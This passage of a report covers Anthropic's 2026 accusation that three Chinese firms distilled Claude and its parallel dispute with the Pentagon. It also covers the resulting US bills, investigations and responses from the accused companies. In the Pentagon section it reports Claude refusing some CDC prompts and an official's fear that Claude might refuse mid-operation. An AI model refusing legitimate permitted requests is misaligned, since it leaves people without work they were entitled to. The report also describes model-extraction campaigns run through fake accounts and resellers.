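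He also accepts that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips, which fits awkwardly with the claim that the controls are working. A supporter of the controls can credit them when a Chinese model is behind and blame smuggling or distillation when it is close. DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. Working out how much of that gap the controls caused would require knowing how good V4 would have been if DeepSeek could have bought as many Blackwells as it wanted.

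## The dispute with the Pentagon in the same week

When Anthropic accused the three companies on Monday 23 February, it was also in a dispute with the US Defense Department over what the military could do with Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei the next day and gave him until Friday to drop Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei refused, and on Friday President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

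### What the two sides wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the dispute. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

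In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

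In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the first limit was necessary even if the department asked only for lawful uses, because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to control them.

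Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, was worried about depending on one supplier. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael said on a podcast that the question made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up" during the next operation and Claude refused to help (Fortune, 2026).

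### The week, day by day

| Date in 2026 | Distillation | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI and Google publish their warnings; MiniMax releases M2.5 | Amodei gives the New York Times an interview about military AI |
| Monday 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reporters learn that Hegseth will meet Amodei |
| Tuesday 24 February | – | Hegseth meets Amodei and sets a deadline |
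| Thursday 26 February | – | Amodei refuses |
| Friday 27 February | – | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 3–4 March | – | Hegseth signs the formal designation, and Anthropic receives it a day later |

Hegseth brought his deputy, the department's top lawyer and several other senior officials to the Tuesday meeting, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

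Hegseth then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday. (*A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives 5:01.) If Anthropic did not agree, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to do defence work, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

In his refusal on Thursday, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

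At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth had signed the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memo that justified the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

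### What "supply chain risk" means

In 2010 Congress let the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might use their products for sabotage or spying. A clear example would be a foreign manufacturer that hid a back door in a network switch. The secretary must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Amodei said the government had never applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company before.

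Hegseth's post went much further than this law allows. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. If a contractor made missile guidance software and used Claude only to answer questions about staff holidays, the law would let the secretary keep Claude out of the guidance software, but under Hegseth's post the contractor would have had to stop using Claude entirely. Taken literally, the post would also have barred Amazon, an Anthropic investor that sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, from renting servers to Anthropic.

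The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The district court found no support for this. The military runs its own fixed copies of Claude, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. This does not fully answer Michael's worry about refusals, because a fixed model can still refuse a request if it was trained to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the military tests each new model before using it, so it has a chance to find such refusals.

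### Why Anthropic published on that Monday

No direct evidence has emerged of why Anthropic chose 23 February. No known internal message or testimony connects the date to the Pentagon talks, so commentators have had to infer a motive from the timing and from what Anthropic wrote.

#### To help in the Pentagon talks

The Chinese technology site 36Kr called the post a lobbying document timed to coincide with the negotiations, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. In 36Kr's view, Anthropic was invoking the threat from China to win a contract dispute. Hegseth met Amodei the day after the post, not on the same day, as ChinaTalk has it. This timing fits 36Kr's theory slightly better, since Hegseth's staff could have read the accusation before the meeting.

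Anthropic used its record on China to argue for its value to the military. In his Thursday statement, Amodei wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wrote that it had stopped Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks and supported export controls.

However, Amodei did not mention distillation, the fake accounts or any of the three companies in his main public argument, three days after Anthropic published the accusation. That omission would be odd if Anthropic had published it to impress the Pentagon. The district court also describes months of emails between Amodei and Michael about surveillance, autonomous weapons, contract language and press coverage, but its description does not include the Chinese campaigns.

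The overlap is also less striking than it looks, because the two sides had been negotiating since the autumn and newspapers had covered the dispute since January. A post in almost any week of January or February would have appeared during it. Only the post's timing, one day before the meeting, needs explaining. Neither side appears to have said whether Anthropic set the publication date before or after Hegseth's office arranged the meeting.

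#### To influence chip policy

The post provides the best evidence for this motive, because Anthropic used its findings to defend export controls while the government was still working out the terms of H200 sales to China. Anthropic gave the story first to Fox News, which has a large Republican audience, and that would make sense for a company trying to influence a Republican administration. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox that naming the companies might prompt "thoughtful government action" and that advanced chips still "very much matter".

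This explains the content of Anthropic's accusation better than its timing, because the argument over chip sales had already lasted for months. Fox's audience does not settle the question either, because the officials who could restrict chip sales were in the same administration as Hegseth.

#### Coincidence

Fox News and Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* reported the accusation and the Pentagon dispute together without suggesting that one had caused the other. Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon to publish in late February. OpenAI and Google had issued their own warnings about distillation eleven days earlier, when politicians and reporters were paying attention to the subject. OpenAI had no similar dispute with the Pentagon, so a company could evidently have other reasons to raise the issue that month.

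The investigation weakly supports the same conclusion. Klein said the campaigns had lasted from weeks to months. He did not say how long Anthropic had investigated them, but tracing 24,000 accounts to three companies probably took more than a few days. Anthropic also said it had watched MiniMax's campaign until the new model's launch. If that model was M2.5, Anthropic could not have finished the post before 12 February, which left eleven days for the final work. But a company can also finish a report and hold it until a useful moment.

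Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, offered an explanation that doesn't require a tactical link between the accusation and the Pentagon dispute. It argued that Amodei considers any highly capable AI dangerous without constraints, whoever controls it, and therefore objected both to Chinese companies copying Claude and to the American military using it without limits. It still said that Anthropic had taken part in America's narrative of technological competition with China.

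Chip policy is the best supported of these explanations for why Anthropic published, because Anthropic made that argument itself. It is not known whether Anthropic also chose the day with Hegseth in mind.

### How people used one affair to argue about the other

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the Chinese campaigns in his post on 27 February, but Hegseth's critics soon connected them to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had not declared DeepSeek a supply chain risk. Cole McFaul, a researcher at Toner's centre at Georgetown, told Axios that the dispute was "a failure for the United States", because the government might lose access to some of the country's best models.

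Axios acknowledged that the Navy and the Pentagon had already banned their own staff from using DeepSeek. The comparison is still fair on one point, because a supply chain designation, unlike a staff ban, can force outside contractors to stop using a product.

A Council on Foreign Relations article contrasted Washington's attack on Anthropic with a month of strong Chinese model releases. Its examples included MiniMax's M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the two models Anthropic's accusation most plausibly concerned. If the accusation is correct, some of the progress the article warned about may have come from distilling Claude.

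Others used the Pentagon dispute against Anthropic's argument about safeguards. In February Anthropic had warned that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for mass surveillance and cyberattacks. An article on LexisNexis argues that this warning "collapses" when American companies supply their own models for such uses, and cites OpenAI's permissive military contract. The criticism is reasonable when applied to the American industry but weaker against Anthropic, which was losing government business because it had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. It also does not address the concern that criminals could use a model without safeguards.

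The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese outlets enjoyed the irony that the US government had restricted Anthropic on national security grounds. Some asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could force companies to hand it over. Anthropic had made much the same argument about Chinese-controlled companies when it barred them in September 2025.

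The comparison has limits, because Anthropic publicly refused and then sued the government. A commenter on the Taiwanese forum PTT asked whether Liang Wenfeng would dare to tell the Chinese military what it could not do with DeepSeek.

People who agreed about China took opposite sides in the Pentagon dispute. Saif Khan, who had warned that H200s would be a lifeline for China, joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ChinaTalk joined the same brief. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Mahmood had condemned Chinese distillation before Congress on the institute's behalf.

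### The dispute by late 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. The results conflict.

On 27 August the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found the wider penalties "illegal and baseless". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

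On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

The administration has also been inconsistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had told contractors to remove Anthropic's products, then told them within a month that they could disregard the order for now. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026). Five days later the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, joined the FBI and CISA in accusing Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The NSA had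 begun using Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, according to news reports cited by the district court.

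## Washington's response: the letter to the House, investigations and bills

Anthropic may have written to the House of Representatives about distillation in February 2026, but neither the company nor the House appears to have published such a letter. Its date, addressee and requests are unknown, as is whether it added anything to the blog post of 23 February. Much more is publicly known about how Congress and the White House responded to the accusation.

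### Whether there was a letter

Two House committees came closest to describing a letter from Anthropic to Congress when they wrote to the software company Anysphere on 29 April. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that several American AI companies had disclosed the campaigns in February "both to Congress and publicly". Their footnote cites OpenAI's memo to the select committee and Anthropic's blog post, so the statement would be accurate even if only OpenAI had written to Congress.

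The House Select Committee on China's April report on Chinese AI cited the blog post for Anthropic's figures and did not mention a letter. The committee was the natural recipient for one, since OpenAI had written to it eleven days before Anthropic's post. Toner and Mahmood also cited the post when they testified to Congress in April. This does not prove that Anthropic sent nothing, because a private letter or briefing might not be cited. Anthropic did write to two senators in June, but that letter was about Alibaba.

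In its February post, Anthropic called in general terms for "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry, policymakers and the wider AI community, and members of Congress worked out the penalties.

### The select committee's report

The committee published its report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on 16 April. Most of its eight findings concern chips and the machines that make them. The seventh is that China extracts abilities from American AI models "through industrial-scale fraud".

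The committee relied on Anthropic for the figures on Claude but did its own research on the resellers. It found that programmers had made roughly 11,000 modified copies of two free programs for relaying requests. One reseller listed Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University as customers, advertised "model distillation training" as a use of its service, and included the cost of banned accounts in its fees. Another supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of API use a day. Much of this comes from the resellers' own websites, where they have a reason to exaggerate. The evidence shows that a reseller openly sought distillers as customers, but not that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax bought from it.

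The committee also found that the resellers' traffic ran over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concluded that companies answerable to the Chinese state could access every prompt and answer. This overstates what the telecom companies can see. Internet traffic is normally encrypted, so they can tell who is connecting to a reseller but usually cannot read the messages. The reseller can read them, and Chinese law could require it to hand them over.

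The committee called the distillation campaigns "state-adjacent, and strategically directed", but Anthropic had told Fox News in February that it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated them.

Mahmood gave the committee a further argument on the day it published the report. He noted that the best Chinese models had stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and argued that copying would naturally produce such a steady gap but independent innovation was very unlikely to produce one. But the gap could also come from Chinese researchers reading American papers, or from a constant shortage of chips. Mahmood conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

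The committee made four recommendations on distillation:

- The Commerce Department should consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences to supply them.
- The State Department should assess whether distillation by state-affiliated companies threatens national security, and refer suitable cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.
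- Congress should define adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

The Trump administration had already proposed the centre in July 2025, but an official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for it.

Defining distillation as a technology transfer could cause problems for Anthropic, because export rules mainly put duties on the supplier. If Claude's answers to a Chinese company counted as a controlled export, Anthropic might have to show that it had tried to find out who was behind each account. The committee did not say whether a company deceived by a fake account would be liable.

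### The White House memo

A week later, on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo to federal agencies. He wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He warned that distillers could remove the models' security measures and the mechanisms that keep them "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

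According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government committed in the memo to tell American AI companies about the attackers and their methods, help the companies coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It promised only to "explore a range of measures" to punish the attackers. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

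Competition law limits what rival AI companies can tell each other, which made it harder for them to coordinate. A cautious company lawyer might worry that regulators would treat regular exchanges about banned accounts as collusion. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that this uncertainty was limiting what the companies shared. The Just Security article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which had asked the government to declare such sharing lawful, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

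In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The government did not announce a penalty with the accusation.

### What the bill would punish

On 15 April, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill that would create penalties, with Moolenaar as its first cosponsor. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The requests used for the extraction must also bypass the owner's access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's answers.

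The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the requests from all the circumstances, including their volume, pattern and timing, a focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. These are close to the signs Anthropic described in February.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou uses 500 disguised accounts to send Claude two million programming questions in the three months before it releases a coding model. The accounts meet the first part of the definition. Officials could infer from the volume, subject and timing of the questions that the company was training on the answers, without examining its model or training data. But ordinary programming can produce a similar pattern, so officials would have to read some of the requests to tell the difference.

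The bill does not set a standard of proof, such as "more likely than not". It also gives the accused company no hearing before the government publishes its name.

### Who would decide the penalties

The State Department would have 180 days to work with other agencies to identify who had carried out such attacks and who had supplied the accounts. AI companies could contribute evidence voluntarily. Three kinds of penalty could follow.

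| Penalty | Who decides | Required or optional | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers | State Department, with other agencies | Required for those it identifies as attackers in the past year | Publicity |
| Entity List | A committee of several agencies, by majority vote | The vote is required, but a listing is not | Suppliers need a licence to send the company US technology |
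| Blocking sanctions | The president | Optional | Freezes the company's property in the US and stops Americans from dealing in it |

The Commerce Department can already put a company on the Entity List without the bill. The agencies that decide need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. They can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

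The bill's timetable could leave some of the February campaigns outside its compulsory Entity List vote, which covers only attacks that happen after the State Department completes its assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June and the vote by 30 July. If the department used all its time, the vote would cover a single month of attacks.

The public list covers attacks "in the past year", so a list published on 30 June 2027 would leave out everything in Anthropic's original accusation. DeepSeek and Moonshot could still appear on it for the traffic Anthropic attributed to them in July 2026. Anthropic has published no dated count for MiniMax since February, so MiniMax might not appear. The president could impose blocking sanctions on all three for their earlier conduct.

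Huizenga kept these provisions in the version he offered in June as an amendment to a larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The main change was to put the Commerce Department, which already runs the Entity List, in charge of the assessment and the public list.

### What a listing would do to a company that gives its models away

An Entity List designation restricts what Americans can send to a company. If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, suppliers would need a licence to sell it American chips or software, and with a presumption of denial they would rarely get one. The most advanced chips are already barred from China, so Moonshot would mainly lose access to weaker ones, such as the H200, that it might otherwise buy legally. Americans could still download Kimi, because the designation doesn't restrict what they receive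 from a listed company. Just Security expects that cloud providers and websites hosting the models would also have to check their dealings with a listed company more carefully.

Zhipu's case suggests that listing a company may achieve little. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026, and it has continued to release strong models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in November that the US standards institute had called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. Zhipu might have done better with American chips, but the listing did not stop it from giving its models away or, if Anthropic is right, from distilling Claude.

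Blocking sanctions would go much further. An American travel company that runs Kimi on its own servers, for example, would have to stop any payments its licence requires it to make to Moonshot, unless the government made an exception. If the company downloaded the model for free and has no other contact with Moonshot, its position is less clear. Just Security says sanctions would raise "hard questions" for such companies, and suggests exemptions and a period to wind down existing arrangements.

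### The inquiry into Airbnb and Anysphere

American companies were already building products on Chinese models. On 29 April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and had called it "fast and cheap", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

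Anysphere makes Cursor, a programming tool with more than a million daily users. On 19 March it released a model called Composer 2 without saying what the model was based on. Within hours, an outside developer found an internal name in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. An Anysphere co-founder then admitted it was "a miss" not to mention Kimi.

Anthropic had not said which Kimi model Moonshot used the exchanges for, but K2.5 is one of the two most plausible candidates. If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude, Cursor's customers may have been using some of Claude's programming ability through a cheaper product that competes with Claude Code. The chairmen wrote as though this were settled, describing the "theft" of capabilities that Chinese companies then gave away as open-weight models, but they gave no further evidence about K2.5 in the letter.

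The letter contains other careless claims. It attributes the 16 million exchanges to disclosures by "multiple" American companies, although the figure is Anthropic's and covers only Claude. It also says that Chinese models' share of the world's AI use rose from 1 percent to 30 percent in about a year, citing a post on the blogging site Medium.

The chairmen asked Anysphere for its contracts with Chinese companies, its reasons for choosing Kimi, any security tests, and a full account of where customers' code went. They set deadlines of 13 May for the documents and 20 May for a briefing. Moolenaar said that Chinese companies could pass data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government. That depends on who runs the model. If Anysphere runs Kimi on American servers, Moonshot does not receive the code. Moonshot could still have hidden a flaw in the model, so the question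 about security tests was sensible.

The committees later added the delivery company DoorDash to their investigation and published their findings on 20 November. They concluded that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. They compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argued that models would be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, change it and rename it.

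The committees also stated that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They had received classified briefings, so they may have seen better evidence than the public has. Two of their recommendations, neither binding on the government, were to build American alternatives and to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

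The first problem is evidence. As Just Security points out, the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies that say they are the victims. The government's assessment could be better because officials can use intelligence and compare reports from several AI companies. But under the bill, they could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission. The government might therefore put Moonshot on the attackers list without publishing any more evidence than Anthropic did in February.

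Huizenga responds that the sanctions are discretionary. In *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, from the Michigan radio station WIRX, he described the bill's public part as a name-and-shame list. Just Security supports the discretion because it lets the president offer to hold back sanctions if a company stops. Discretion protects against a hasty sanction, but not against a mistaken entry on the list, which could stay on the department's website for up to five years.

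The bill could also apply to ordinary research, because it covers the training of "another AI model" whether or not that model competes with the one it learned from. A doctoral student in Shanghai who buys Claude's answers from a reseller to train a small program for sorting medical notes would meet the definition. So would a French start-up that trains on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms, even though France is not one of the bill's countries of concern. The bill applies only to foreigners, so it would not cover an American start-up that did the same.

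The bill gives research some protection. It describes authorised training as "a legitimate research method" and exempts anything the model's owner permits. But this leaves Anthropic and its competitors to decide which research is lawful, and they could change their terms at any time. The bill also states that helping people in China reach the open internet does not by itself make someone a supplier of fraudulent accounts.

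The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so a developer that releases its weights gets nothing from it. This is the best argument that the bill favours the large American companies. Wider restrictions on Chinese models would help the same companies. Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, reportedly beat leading American models on some tests at about a tenth of the running cost. If Anysphere had to give up Kimi, it might have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for a model, even though it competes with their programming tools.

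Supporters reply that developing the models costs far more than copying them. A sponsor of a related bill said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs H.R. 8283, adds that the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls, because a Chinese company can distil an American model instead of training its own. This argument overstates what distillation can replace, since a company that distils a model still needs chips.

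Industry groups told Congress that checking customers against the new lists would burden cloud companies. Just Security, which supports the bill, calls their concerns legitimate.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 on 22 April to approve H.R. 8283 with amendments, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

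Just Security wrote that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence act, which it nearly always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that act and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

The related bill that Johnson described is milder. It would have the US standards institute write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. It has sponsors from both parties but does not appear to have become law either.

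The White House has carried out part of its April memo through the September advisory, in which three security agencies gave companies warning signs to look for. The government has been slower to impose penalties. In October AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argued that the administration already had several tools it could use, and in November Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions. As of early December, the United States does not appear to have put DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax on the Entity List or frozen their property for distilling Claude.

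## The response from the accused companies and from Beijing

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have issued any formal statements about Anthropic's February accusation, although two Moonshot employees commented in July during a dispute over a new model. The Chinese government said almost nothing in February, but by September it was threatening countermeasures.

### What the companies said

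| Accusation in 2026 | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 February | No known reply | No formal reply | No formal reply |
| Online rumours and the White House, July, about Kimi K3 | Not accused | An executive and an employee reject it | Not accused |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | No known reply | No known reply | No known reply |
| Anthropic, 10 September | No reply to Bloomberg | Declines to comment | No known reply |

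On 24 February the Chinese financial press reported that Moonshot and MiniMax had made no formal response. Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* suggested that they preferred to be judged by their results. Kimi K2.5 had earned more in its first 20 days than Moonshot had in the whole of 2025, and MiniMax's M2.5 had become the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models. The models' popularity is little evidence against the accusation, because a model that had learned from Claude might well be popular too.

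Moonshot's first known comment on distillation came almost five months later, just after it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models. *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, called this the company's first response on the subject. Huang was answering rumours, since the White House did not accuse Moonshot until the next day.

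Huang credited K3's performance to three inventions, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李's (2026) report for National Business Daily. The first was a new optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. Huang said it made 20 trillion tokens of training text as useful as 40 trillion. The second lets the model handle very long inputs more efficiently, and the third improves how information passes between its layers.

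All of this could be true without contradicting Anthropic, because the inventions concern K3's design and pre-training, and a company can fine-tune a model of any design on Claude's answers. Anthropic had said that Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, not that Kimi was a copy of it. Neither newspaper reports Huang commenting on those exchanges.

Huang had some support from Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI. Ball accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to the same National Business Daily report, though he criticized K3 because open-weight models reduce the leading developers' profits.

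Another employee, Randy Xian, replied to the White House on X on 23 July. Xian wrote that Claude Fable 5 was released to the public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS". "Guinness World Record stuff," Xian added, as quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off a few days later, so Xian's first date, 1 July, was probably the day it came back. Moonshot could have used it for a few days in June and two weeks in July. That is far too little time to pre-train a model of K3's size, but fine-tuning is much quicker. Moonshot could therefore have used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of K3's training, but most of K3's abilities must have come from elsewhere.

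Anthropic's September report supports Xian on this point, because the only attempt to distil Fable that it mentions was Zhipu's. Xian's post did not address older Claude models or the claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026) reproduces that claim.

In September, Bloomberg asked Moonshot and DeepSeek about Anthropic's allegation that they had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to the inquiry, which Bloomberg had sent outside office hours, according to a report on a Taiwanese news site, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

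On 12 September, Moonshot published a statement saying that online rumours about its founder and employees were malicious inventions and that it had gone to the police. The passage quoted in 证券时报's *月之暗面，刚刚发声！* (2026) does not mention Anthropic or Claude.

The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, and anything it said about its training data could have caused trouble with regulators or investors later. An innocent company might also have stayed silent because arguing with Anthropic would keep the story in the news.

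### How investors reacted

MiniMax was the only one of the three companies with publicly traded shares. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that the shares had risen 5.5 percent to HK$886.50 by 11:05 a.m. on 24 February. They had fallen more than 13 percent the day before, but the accusation cannot have caused that drop because Anthropic published it at 2 a.m. Hong Kong time on 24 February, after the previous day's trading had ended.

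Zhipu's shares moved in the same way, falling nearly 23 percent on the 23rd and rising 15.9 percent the next morning. Anthropic had not yet accused Zhipu of anything, so investors were probably reacting to news about the Chinese AI industry in general, or to Zhipu's admission that it was short of computing power. If the accusation hurt MiniMax's share price that morning, other buying more than made up for it. It is unclear whether MiniMax filed anything about the accusation with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

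The accusations do not seem to have deterred private investors from backing Moonshot either. In February the company had begun a funding round at a target valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion, according to Deep News. Southern Metropolis Daily reported in July that Moonshot was about to complete a round at roughly $31.5 billion and would then seek another at $50 billion. The valuation might have risen even faster without the accusations.

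### What Beijing said in February

At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 24 February, an AFP reporter said that Anthropic had accused the three companies of "illegally extracting capabilities from its Claude chatbot" and had called this a national security risk. The reporter asked the ministry for comment, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied, "I'm not familiar with that." The exchange appears in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026).

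At the same briefing, Reuters asked whether DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, and whether Chinese firms had any lawful way to use them. Mao said she was not familiar with that either. She added that China had repeatedly made clear its position on American chip exports, but she gave no position on distillation.

The ministry may have heard of the accusation despite Mao's answer. The next day she said she was "not familiar with the specifics" of a Russian claim about nuclear weapons for Ukraine, then set out China's views on nuclear war. The phrase seems to be a way of declining to discuss an allegation. The English transcript of that second briefing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), contains no questions about Anthropic.

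The Chinese embassy in Washington commented that week on the chip claim, but neither it nor the Commerce Ministry appears to have replied to Anthropic's distillation accusation in February or March.

When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled businesses from Claude in September 2025, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools or weapons, according to 李's report in the Chinese edition of Global Times, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*. The ministry ignored Anthropic's accusation in February. A likely reason is that the US government had not yet threatened to punish anyone for distilling Claude.

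### How Beijing's position hardened

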